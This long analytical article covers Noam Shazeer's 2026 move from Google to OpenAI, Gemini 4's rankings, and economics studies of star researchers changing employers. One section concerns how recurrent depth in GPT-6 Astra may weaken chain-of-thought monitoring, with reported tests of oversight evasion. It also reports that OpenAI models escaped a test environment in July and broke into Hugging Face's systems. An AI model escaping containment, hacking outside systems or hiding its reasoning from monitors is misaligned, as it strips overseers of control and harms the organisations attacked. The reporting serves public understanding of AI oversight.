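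Citing earlier reporting, 龙 wrote that Shazeer had accused employees concerned about the situation in Gaza of antisemitic tendencies. The Wallstreetcn article presents both disputes as background to his career, not as a reason for leaving.

Huxiu did link the forum dispute to Shazeer's departure. Zhao wrote that strict control of speech at large technology companies did not suit Shazeer's personality, and that moderators had deleted his posts and restricted his posting. Zhao contrasted this with OpenAI's reputation for openness and the lack of reports that it polices internal discussion. The article again cites no source for the link, and a lack of reports is poor evidence about a company's internal rules. Neither Nolan nor Axios mentioned the forum dispute in their coverage of the departures.

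Woo covers both companies, so she would be better placed than most reporters to know of a connection. On 18 June she discussed Shazeer's exit on The Information's daily programme, in an episode titled "Why Google Star AI Researcher Joined OpenAI". The site's description of the episode gives no reason for the move and does not mention the forum.

The dates also give the theory little support. Shazeer stayed for more than a year after the exchange about gender, and for about seven months after The Information's article, which Huxiu dates to November 2025. Resentment can last that long, and a further dispute could have gone unreported. But treating the posts as a cause means assuming continuing anger on his side or pressure from Google to leave, and no witness has described either.

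### The chance to work on new architectures

The evidence for this explanation is more direct because it concerns the job Shazeer accepted, leading architecture research at OpenAI. That work also resembles what he did before he managed large projects, when he wrote his solo papers on multi-query attention and gated feed-forward layers.

Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), a commentary first published on the messaging service WeChat, links the move to a search for a successor to the transformer. It cites a Google DeepMind paper on the transformer's difficulty in tracking something that keeps changing. If a text describes a ball under one of three cups and then lists a hundred swaps, a recurrent network can store the ball's position and update it after each swap. A transformer keeps no such record, so it has to work out the answer from the stored keys and values for the whole list,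 in a fixed number of layers. It can write down the position after each swap and refer back to it, but that takes many extra tokens. The commentary compares this to searching through old notes instead of updating a memory.

A design that solved this problem cheaply would be valuable to OpenAI, which lost about $39 billion in 2025 by the commentary's estimate. That explains why OpenAI would want Shazeer, but it is weaker evidence of why he would want to join OpenAI. Google has the same technical problem, and its researchers wrote the paper about it. According to Huxiu's staff article, Google also gave him full control of Gemini's underlying architecture. If that is true, it is harder to see what he lacked there.

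Shazeer may have lacked time for risky new designs, because a Gemini co-lead also has to help deliver the next model and manage many people's work. A narrower job could let him spend most of his day on the part of the work he seems to like best. This could plausibly explain a change of job, but it would explain a change of employer only if Google could not or would not offer him a similar role. There is no public account of whether he asked for one.

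## Google and OpenAI in the months after the move

Two days after Shazeer's announcement, another prominent Google researcher, John Jumper, left DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Nolan reported that two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. There is little reason to think that one departure caused the other, since Jumper worked in London and was known for research on proteins, Shazeer worked on language models in California, and they chose different companies.

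Several of Google's troubles began before either departure. David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left in February, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Kan and colleagues wrote in August that they had warned clients a few months earlier about the many people leaving Gemini's reinforcement learning teams. These teams handle a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In May, a group of DeepMind's London staff began a campaign for union recognition. The April agreement with the US military triggered the campaign, but some of the anger dated from February 2025, when Google dropped a public promise about weapons and surveillance.

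Gemini's growth among developers was also slowing. Kan and colleagues estimated that the tokens Google processed for developers who use Gemini directly rose from 10 billion to 16 billion a minute in the first quarter of 2026, and to 22 billion in the second. Growth fell from 60% to 38%, but this is a mild sign of trouble because the increase was 6 billion both times. Only the last 13 days of the second quarter came after Shazeer's announcement.

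### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developers' conference in May and promised to release it in June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, and by 10 August Nolan had counted three missed deadlines. In the meantime, Google released several Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper Gemini models.

Kan and colleagues wrote on 7 August that Google had silently cancelled the model, but three days later Nolan quoted a Google spokesperson saying it was still in testing. Both accounts could be true if Google kept testing a model it no longer planned to sell.

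Google apparently never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, assessed the first Gemini 4 model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists Google's previous model above the Flash class as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was more than seven months old. If Google had released 3.5 Pro in the summer, that would have been the previous model.

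Shazeer's exit can hardly explain the first missed deadline. A model due in June should have been almost finished by the 17th, and its main design decisions must have been made much earlier. Kan and colleagues had heard industry gossip that 3.5 Pro was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. 3.5 Pro's weaknesses probably came from work done while Shazeer was a co-lead. Losing him may have made them harder to fix, but so may losing the reinforcement learning staff.

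### The reorganisation of 5 August

On 5 August Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu became responsible for Gemini's development, the Gemini app and Google's tools for AI developers. Hassabis wrote to staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture.

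Jeff Dean's departure became public the same day. He was leaving after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with three other senior Google researchers, Oriol Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. The company plans to automate scientific research, starting with large machine learning experiments. Dean had told Patel that Google developed each new Gemini model by a process of elimination, which is close to what Discovery Loop plans to automate first.

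Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini together since 2024, and all three departures became public within seven weeks. Kan and colleagues described Kavukcuoglu as the one remaining co-lead, so Google kept at least one person who knew how the model was made.

A Google spokesperson said that Hassabis's change of role and Dean's exit were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Peter J. Liu, a former Google researcher, linked the two events to each other and to Shazeer's exit in a post he later deleted, and predicted that more people would leave. Dean may well have started planning his company before the summer's troubles, and could have been working on it while Shazeer was still at Google, because a company with four founders and several outside investors takes time to arrange.

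The Decoder noted that Dean's announcement did not thank Google, and suggested that there might be more to his exit than he had said. The evidence for this is thin. Dean soon posted a warm farewell to his colleagues, and Alphabet was investing in his company and supplying its cloud computing.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the reorganisation moved power from London, where Hassabis works, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. One said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its independence in research. If the engineers are right, this change also began before August, and possibly before June.

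### Alphabet's shares

Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news of 5 August, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Shazeer had left seven weeks earlier, so his exit was no longer news. No one can tell how much of the fall was due to Hassabis, to Dean and his co-founders, or to what investors took the changes to mean for the delayed model.

No report of the June announcement seems to give a share price reaction, so the two dates cannot be properly compared. If Shazeer posted after 5 p.m. in California, the US exchanges had been closed for four hours. Investors could then respond in normal trading on Thursday 18 June, but the exchanges were closed on Friday for Juneteenth. By Monday investors also knew about Jumper's departure, so even an accurate figure for the following week would combine the reactions to both departures.

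Investors may also care less than researchers do about who leads Gemini. Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was nearly a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic. He said Google could do very well without the best model because it also has its own chips, a cloud business and popular products.

### Gemini 4 and the forecast that Google was finished

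Google released the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September. At first, only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Two stronger models, Carbon and Neon, followed within seven weeks. Artificial Analysis scored all three on its Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work.

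| Model | Date of result | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 53 | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 59 | First |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 61 | Third |

The company introduced a new version of the index between the first two results, so the rise from 53 to 59 doesn't measure progress. Argon's 23-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is a fairer measure, because both models were scored on the older version.

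When Artificial Analysis announced Argon's result, it said Google was again one of the top three laboratories. Its page for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, ranks Argon eighth of 223 comparable models. Both can be true because one laboratory can have several models near the top. Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. It cost less per task than Astra only because of a temporary 50% discount.

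Carbon's result was better. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks it first overall and first on four of the index's nine tests. It came second on a separate index of coding agents (programs that carry out software tasks on their own), scoring 59 to Claude Opus 5.5's 62. Coding was the weakness DeepMind's engineers had complained about in August. Google again limited access to selected users.

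The lead lasted three weeks at most. By the time Neon appeared, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were both ahead, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon scored only one point higher than Carbon, which by then had a score of 60, but it was about 17% cheaper per task and 40% faster. It scored about the same on coding as Anthropic's two best models, at roughly half the cost. Neon also replaced Argon in the Gemini app, so ordinary users could try it, according to Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026).

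These results are a clear test of a forecast made on 7 August, 82 days before Carbon took first place. Kan and colleagues put Gemini in eighth or ninth place, did not expect Gemini 4 to reverse its decline, and wrote that Google's chance of having the best model again had "dropped to zero".

Kan and colleagues were right about 3.5 Pro but wrong about its successor. Few people could use Carbon, it did not lead in coding and other companies soon overtook it, but a probability of zero rules out even a brief lead. A broad index from an independent tester is a reasonable way to decide which model is best.

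They had also considered how Google might recover. At best, they thought, new leaders could start over, perhaps after buying a start-up, but this had almost no chance of working. The recovery came too quickly for a fresh start to explain it. Google was already training Gemini 4 when the leadership changed, so much of the work probably began under Hassabis, Dean and Vinyals.

In July they had also predicted that Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, would probably both have better models than Google by the end of 2026. With six weeks left in the year, neither was ahead of Google on the main index, although both had beaten Carbon in October on one of the index's tests, a simulation of office work.

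Shazeer may have helped to design Gemini 4 too, and may have made some of the important decisions before he left. Google had begun training it by early August, and the experiments behind a large model start months before training. Its success therefore doesn't show that Google could do without him, but it does show that Google could finish a very strong model despite losing three of its technical leaders in seven weeks. The effect of their absence on later models, which they had no chance to plan, will take longer to appear.

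### Shazeer's first months at OpenAI

No paper, talk or model credit with Shazeer's name on it seems to have appeared since he announced his move. This is weak evidence of how much he has done, because fewer than six months have passed and OpenAI keeps the designs of its leading models secret. An architecture group's early experiments would normally stay inside the company even if they went very well.

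龙 reported in June that OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market, but the listing does not seem to have happened yet. If Shazeer received shares when he joined, he probably still can't sell them on an exchange.

OpenAI's most important release in this period was GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 78 days after Shazeer's post. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas, in the company's largest training run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI.

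Two days earlier, The Information had reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which runs text through the same transformer layers more than once before producing the next token. It was easy to suspect a connection to Shazeer, a famous designer of transformers whom OpenAI had just hired to lead its architecture research.

OpenAI had not confirmed the report when Astra came out. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said the company was not discussing the model's architecture. News articles did not always make this clear. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, presented the method as fact. He also wrote that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other staff had said they limited its use. The parts of Pachocki's post that others have quoted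 mention "architecture changes" but not recurrent depth.

Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about language model design, thought Astra very likely used some form of the method. He based this on the report itself, promising published research and what Pachocki said about the model's depth. He admitted that Pachocki's words would also fit a model that simply had more layers.

### How recurrent depth works

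An ordinary transformer passes each token's vector once through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters, and then predicts the next token. A looped transformer sends the vectors from the last layer back to the first and runs them through the same stack again before it predicts the next token.

Raschka's example was Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model released in July 2026. It has 22 layers and runs through them twice, which makes 44 passes. The 23rd pass uses the parameters of layer 1 again, the 24th uses those of layer 2, and so on. If F stands for everything the 22 layers do and x for the vectors that enter them, the possible designs are

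22 layers once: F(x)

22 layers twice: F(F(x))

44 separate layers: G(F(x))

where G is a second set of 22 layers with parameters of its own. The looped model is a special case of the 44-layer model, in which G has to equal F. It therefore can't do anything that the larger model could not, but it needs less memory for its parameters.

| Design | Layers stored | Layer passes per token | Sets of keys and values per token |
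|---|---|---|---|
| 22 layers, run once | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 22 layers, run twice | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| 44 layers, run once | 44 | 44 | 44 |

The loop saves less memory than you would expect from the first column. About a quarter of Nanbeige's 3 billion parameters are used to turn tokens into vectors and the final vectors into predictions, and the loop does not repeat them. The 22 layers hold the other 2.25 billion or so, and 44 separate layers would hold about 4.5 billion. With the 0.75 billion outside the loop, the full model would have about 5.25 billion parameters, so the looped model is about 57% of its size.

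The model needs almost as much computation as one with 44 separate layers, and its key-value cache is no smaller. A token's vector has changed by the time it reaches layer 1 again, so the layer calculates a new key and value, and the model has to store both sets. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the two passes. This halved the cache but made the model worse, and they released the version with separate sets.

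They also tried more than two passes, but the gains were small and training became slower and less stable. Using the loop from the start of training worked better than adding it to a model already trained without it.

Raschka traced the idea to "Universal Transformers", a 2018 paper from Google. In an earlier note, he had dated it to a 2025 paper on a more elaborate version, but the 2018 date is correct. Vinyals, Jakob Uszkoreit and Łukasz Kaiser were among the 2018 paper's authors. Uszkoreit and Kaiser had also co-written the original transformer paper with Shazeer, who was not an author on "Universal Transformers".

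A universal transformer applies the same layer repeatedly instead of using a stack of different layers, and it can apply the layer more times to some tokens than to others. After each pass, a small trained function gives the token a halting probability. The model adds up these probabilities and stops processing the token when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a token's probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The total is 0.7 after the second pass and 1.1 after the third, so the model stops after the third. A token whose first probability is 0.96 gets only one pass.

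In a later study, from 2025, that Raschka described, looping barely changed how much information a model could memorize, which depended on its number of parameters. But it improved the model's results on math problems with several steps. That makes sense, because a second pass lets the model do more computation with the information it has stored, without adding parameters to store more.

Reports differ widely on how much computing the method saves. Kahn wrote that looped transformers had matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but did not name the studies. Raschka discussed a September 2026 paper, "SMELT", that attempted a fair comparison. The researchers used mixture-of-experts models and ran the middle half of the layers twice. They made the vectors narrower to offset the extra computation, and added experts to bring the number of parameters back up. They estimated that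 the looped models needed about 7% to 18% less training computation to reach the same quality.

The smaller figure is more plausible for a model like Astra because the comparison held computation, parameters and cache roughly equal and covered models with up to 54 billion parameters, though Astra is probably much larger. A saving of 7% to 18% would be worth a lot of money on a training run with 100,000 processors, but it would not explain most of Astra's advance over earlier models, which Raschka attributed mainly to better training methods and data.

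### Reasoning that nobody can read

Models such as Astra write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs that a model is about to do something it shouldn't. The vectors that pass between layers are long lists of numbers, which people can't read in the same way. A model that can do more work inside its layers may need to write out fewer steps.

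Safety researchers had a recent reason to care about this, because in July OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened, and he called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines.

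Pachocki answered within hours. He wrote that the depth of the calculation in OpenAI's best models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If GPT-4 ran 100 layers for each token, for example, Astra would run at most 200. He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. He promised to explain those reasons later.

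This answer ruled out the most alarming possibility, a model that silently loops hundreds of times before each word. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from the day after The Information's report, described the answer as reassuring for that reason. Its author guessed that Astra used three or four loops and saw no reason why a 32-layer model that runs twice should be harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once.

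Whether a factor of two is small depends on how quickly hidden reasoning improves with depth. The essay cites earlier research on open-weight models, in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks that a model could do without writing anything down. If that held generally, a model with d times the depth could handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(ln d / ln 1.3)

For d = 2 this is about 6. The figure is rough because the models in that research also differed in other ways, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Being able to do longer tasks is also different from being able to deceive a monitor. The essay mentions another estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors.

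Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the possibility that a company might train a model to work with many loops, release it with only a few, and later increase the number with little effort. Pachocki's figure can't rule this out. Published work offers some support for the idea. Researchers trained one small model with varying numbers of loops, averaging 32, and found that it could make good use of 64. However, larger looped models have used two to four, and other experiments became unstable after only a few more. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra's loop count can be increased this way.

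Other critics thought Astra might be harmless but still set a bad example. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

Raschka thought that the report had exaggerated the method's importance and danger. He argued that reusing layers does not stop a model from writing out its reasoning. It adds computation before each token, as a larger ordinary model does. He pointed out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and that few people consider Sol less trustworthy because it writes less. More capable models make fewer mistakes and need fewer corrections.

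This is a good reply to the claim that loops specially hide reasoning, but a weaker reply to Greenblatt, because a company can't make an ordinary model deeper after training it but may be able to add loops. The comparison of Luna and Sol shows only that shorter reasoning is common, and shorter reasoning could be a problem in both cases.

OpenAI confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and called the decline serious. It told reporters that the decline showed up in tests of whether the model could evade oversight. The model, however, still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. Pachocki suggested several remedies, including training models to write down more of their reasoning and directly monitoring the numbers inside them. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on Astra that it had introduced universal monitoring of such models inside the company,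 including their chains of thought.

The cause of the decline is uncertain. According to Raschka, OpenAI's tests linked it mostly to shorter and less informative chains of thought. Recurrent depth could contribute to that, but so could a larger model or a different training method.

### Whether Shazeer could have worked on Astra

Shazeer almost certainly did not choose Astra's basic design. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document required by European law, states that the company did not make Astra by modifying an earlier model. OpenAI collected web pages for training until about May 2026, the month before Shazeer's announcement. Some other training data dated from as late as 6 August.

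These dates don't show when training began, but two outside sources suggest that it was well under way when Shazeer arrived. *GPT 6*, a page of estimates by a commentator on AI models, dates the start to about January 2026 and the end of pre-training to about July. It also gives Astra's internal name as Doug. On 9 July, Kan and colleagues told their clients that OpenAI was working on a much larger model called Doug. Shazeer had announced his move 22 days earlier and may not yet have started work.

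A company has to choose the number and arrangement of a model's layers before pre-training, because the parameters learn to work in that arrangement. Developers can add a loop to a finished model, but Nanbeige's experience suggests that this gives a worse result. If Astra uses recurrent depth, OpenAI's researchers therefore probably chose it months before Shazeer joined. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the product of years of research.

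He joined early enough to have had a small part in the final stages, but there is no evidence that he did. The commentator estimates that reinforcement learning continued until late August, with a two-week pause. OpenAI also delayed the release for extra safety tests. Shazeer might have helped make the finished model cheaper to run, which was the subject of his 2019 paper.

OpenAI may instead have hired him partly because it was already interested in changing the transformer. That would explain why it put him in charge of architecture research. The report about Astra would then be better evidence of what OpenAI wanted from Shazeer than of anything he did there.

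He had more time to contribute to GPT-6.2 Astra, which was ahead of all Google's models by 18 November, five months after his announcement. But OpenAI has not credited him with any part of it, and the similar name suggests that it is an improved version of Astra rather than a new design. A model whose architecture he helped choose from the beginning would probably take more than five months to develop.

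## Studies of what happens when leading researchers change employers

It is too early to measure how Shazeer's move has affected Google or OpenAI, but economists have studied how much other people lose when a star leaves and how well stars do in a new job. The best evidence concerns medical researchers and stock analysts, whose work is easier to measure than an AI researcher's.

The effect of a departure is hard to measure, mainly because researchers choose when to leave. If a leading researcher leaves a laboratory and the laboratory's next model is late, the departure may have caused the delay, or the researcher may have seen the delay coming and left because of it. Comparing the laboratory with others that kept their leading researchers doesn't solve this, because the others may already have been doing better. The same uncertainty applies to the missed deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

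### Collaborators after a sudden death

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 scientists, from a group of 10,349 elite American life scientists, who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger and while still active in research. The timing of a sudden death has little to do with how well a scientist's colleagues are doing, so a later fall in their output is probably a result of the loss. The researchers left out another 136 active scientists whose colleagues could have seen the death coming and prepared for it.

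The 112 stars had 5,267 coauthors at American medical schools. The researchers matched 96% of these coauthors with a control, a scientist with a similar record whose own star collaborator had not died, and compared how the two groups' output changed. If both groups published ten papers a year before the death, and afterwards the coauthors still published ten while the controls published 11, the estimated loss would be about 9%, even though the coauthors' output had not fallen.

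The statistical model, in simplified form, is

expected output = exp(βD + other factors)

where D is 0 before the death and 1 afterwards. The other factors include the calendar year, the coauthor's career stage and fixed differences between people. Output is the number of papers, weighted by how often other papers cite the journal. The estimate of β was −0.086, which means a fall of 8.2%, since e^−0.086 is about 0.918. Its standard error of 0.025 gives a plausible range of roughly 4% to 13%. Papers written without the star fell by about 5%, so the coauthors lost more than the joint papers they could no longer write. The gap became clear only after three or four years, and it did not close.

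Coauthors whose subjects were most similar to the star's had a larger decline. It was 12.2% according to the paper's text, though the coefficients in the results table imply nearly 17%. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the star's connections to funding mattered, so they concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

The study is less informative about employers. Only about 12% of the coauthors worked at the star's institution when the star died. They did no worse than coauthors elsewhere, but the institution may have offset some of their loss, for instance by giving them the star's laboratory space.

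Academics who change jobs, unlike those who die, can still answer old colleagues' questions and write papers with them. Shazeer's move is closer to a death in this respect, because an OpenAI employee can hardly help Google's engineers with the next Gemini. The move could also hurt Google in a way that a death would not, because a competitor gets his future work.

### Star analysts who changed banks

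In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria studied the employer that gains a star. They followed 1,052 stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. All had been ranked among the best analysts in a magazine's annual poll of professional investors. Analysts suit this kind of study because most of them stay in New York, cover the same industry and serve the same clients when they change banks, so the employer is the main thing that changes.

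Star analysts' performance fell by about 20% on average after they changed banks and had not recovered five years later. Those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one did worst, while those who went the other way often avoided a decline. For analysts who moved between banks with similar resources, the decline lasted two years. Of all the stars who moved, 36% left their new bank within three years and another 29% left in the two years after that.

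The hiring banks' share prices fell 0.74% on average when they announced that they had hired a star. No comparable figure exists for OpenAI because its shares did not trade on an exchange when it hired Shazeer.

In a 2008 journal paper, *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Nanda and Linda-Eling Lee found that the decline was especially large among analysts who moved alone. Analysts who brought colleagues or joined a stronger firm showed no significant decline.

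These analysts chose to move, so the estimates are less reliable than those from studies of sudden deaths. Banks tend to hire people after an unusually good year, and someone at the top of a ranking is more likely to fall than rise. Some of the 20% drop would probably have happened without a move. The difference between good and bad destinations is harder to explain this way, although better analysts may also get offers from better banks and find it easier to persuade colleagues to join them.

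OpenAI is at least as good as Google at building large models, so the results for analysts would suggest that Shazeer's performance will dip temporarily or not at all. But he seems to have moved alone, whereas about 30 people from Character.AI joined Google in the 2024 deal. He also spent years learning how to fit models to Google's own chips, but OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on graphics processors. The general principles still apply, though some of his detailed knowledge will be less useful.

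### Research on AI staff

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how losing a star researcher to a rival affects a leading AI laboratory. The closest is probably *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used a database of about 535 million employment records to map moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. The study scored each company using PageRank, a measure invented for ranking web pages. A company scores highly if it hires AI workers from other high-scoring companies.

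Li and colleagues found 136 companies with valuation data whose position in this network had improved sharply. Over the next few years, these companies were worth about 10% more than similar companies without such a jump. That estimate is uncertain, with a range from under 1% to about 21%, and earnings did not clearly rise. The result does not show that hiring raised the companies' value, because a company with improving prospects attracts both researchers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the data because neither was publicly listed.

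In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified about 2,000 of the most cited academic AI scientists and traced some 22,000 of their former students and postdoctoral researchers in the United States. In preliminary results, companies that hired these former trainees produced 8% to 13% more from the same labour and capital. But many of the employers were outside the technology industry, where one specialist might bring methods that nobody else there knew. Google and OpenAI already employ many such people, so one more would normally make less difference.

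### The eight transformer authors

The later careers of the transformer's eight inventors are a more direct comparison, though the sample is very small. All of them had left Google by the end of summer 2023, and seven had helped found companies.

| Author | Left Google | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | Co-founded NEAR, which began with AI and became a blockchain project |
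| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | Joined OpenAI and worked on GPT-4 and its reasoning models |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Co-founded Inceptive, which uses AI to design RNA medicines |
| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Co-founded Adept and Essential AI, then joined Anthropic |
| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Co-founded Adept and Essential AI, then joined Nvidia |
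| Noam Shazeer | 2021 | Co-founded Character.AI, returned to Google in 2024, then chose OpenAI |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Co-founded Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo |

Cohere has been the most valuable of these companies. Its purchase of the German company Aleph Alpha in April 2026 valued the two together at about $20 billion. That is a great success for a founder who was a 20-year-old intern when he worked on the transformer, but Cohere has never had the best general-purpose model.

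Three of the seven companies lost their core teams to much larger ones. Amazon hired most of Adept's leaders in 2024, after Vaswani and Parmar had left, and Google hired Character.AI's founders the same summer. In June 2026 Nvidia hired Essential AI's team, including its chief executive, Vaswani. Axios reported this in the same article as Shazeer's move but treated it differently, as part of an expected consolidation among start-ups. Vaswani moved with colleagues, and doing so made a difference for the stock analysts, but there is little public evidence yet of what the team has done at Nvidia.

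Kaiser is the best precedent for Shazeer because he also went from Google to OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT the year after he arrived, and he later contributed to models that reason at length before they answer. But he was one of many contributors. OpenAI's researchers could read "Attention Is All You Need", and they had been building transformers since 2018, three years before the company hired any of the eight people who wrote the paper.

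Google also did well without most of them. It released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the model immediately topped several broad rankings, although an Anthropic model remained slightly ahead on a popular coding test. Shazeer was the only one of the eight who had returned to Google, so the company built what was then the leading model without the other seven. This is good evidence that Google did not depend on the original team. It is very weak evidence about whether Google depended on Shazeer, because he had been back for 15 months, long enough to influence the model's design.

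For about a year, between Jones's departure and Shazeer's return, none of the eight worked at Google. Google released the first Gemini models during that time, and most people considered them good but behind OpenAI's best. It is hard to tell how much Shazeer contributed to the later improvement, because by then Google was also spending much more on computing and had recently merged its two main AI laboratories.

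Eight careers can't show what generally happens when leading researchers change employers. The eight researchers are famous because their paper succeeded, and their fame helped them raise money. A fair comparison would need equally able researchers who stayed at Google.

### How far this applies to Shazeer

Modern AI teams are much larger than the groups in these studies. The average star in "Superstar Extinction" had 47 coauthors over a career, whereas Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 contributors. One person's own work is a tiny part of such a project, but a co-lead also helps decide which of the others' ideas go into the final training run, and those decisions affect everyone's work. None of the studies measured the effect of losing someone in that position.

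Secrecy makes the results of a move harder to see. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers and found that those who moved into industry published less and patented more. Part of the drop in publishing reflects what employers let people publish, so a count of papers would overstate any loss of productivity. Counting papers worked for medical researchers, but it would tell us little about Shazeer at OpenAI.

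Hiring a researcher is also more valuable when their work is secret. In 2017 a competitor could learn how a transformer worked from the published paper, without hiring anyone who had built it. By 2026, much of what a Gemini co-lead knows is unpublished. Trade secret law bars him from sharing the details, but he can still use the judgment he developed while working with them.

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes an analysis of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the best models, training compute alone explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. This suggests that even a brilliant researcher can do little for a laboratory that can't afford large training runs, which is consistent with what happened to Adept and Character.AI.

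The other 10% to 20% understates researchers' contribution, because the analysis explains only differences between models, and an idea that every laboratory uses creates none. The transformer would count for almost nothing by that measure. Better designs also let a company get more from its chips.

Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* may help to explain why companies pay so much for a few people. It argues that very large pay gaps would arise even if the stars were only slightly better than their colleagues. If a laboratory spends $10 billion on computing and one person's decisions make that computing 1% more productive, that person is worth $100 million to the company. Google's $2.7 billion deal is therefore poor evidence that Shazeer was many times better than the next candidate.

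Lower-status stock analysts can lose resources and perform worse after their employer hires a star, according to research by Fabrizio Ferraro and Matteo Prato described in IESE Insight, a business school publication. The same could happen at OpenAI if Shazeer's group takes chips from other researchers, though a growing supply of chips would make this less likely.

A famous recruit may also attract others. Li and colleagues' estimates imply that if one American company had already hired ten times as many AI workers as another, it would attract about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about nine times in other occupations. The difference is modest, and the same companies may keep attracting people because of their pay or computing power.

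Departures among DeepMind's protein researchers show how hard it is to isolate this effect. By August 2026, 13 of the 29 researchers who wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper had left, according to Nolan, and two of them had followed John Jumper to Anthropic. But DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects during the previous year, so many of them had a reason to leave regardless of Jumper's move.

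No report seems to name anyone who followed Shazeer to OpenAI. Some people may have joined because of him without saying so, but OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022, so they would be hard to detect in staff totals.
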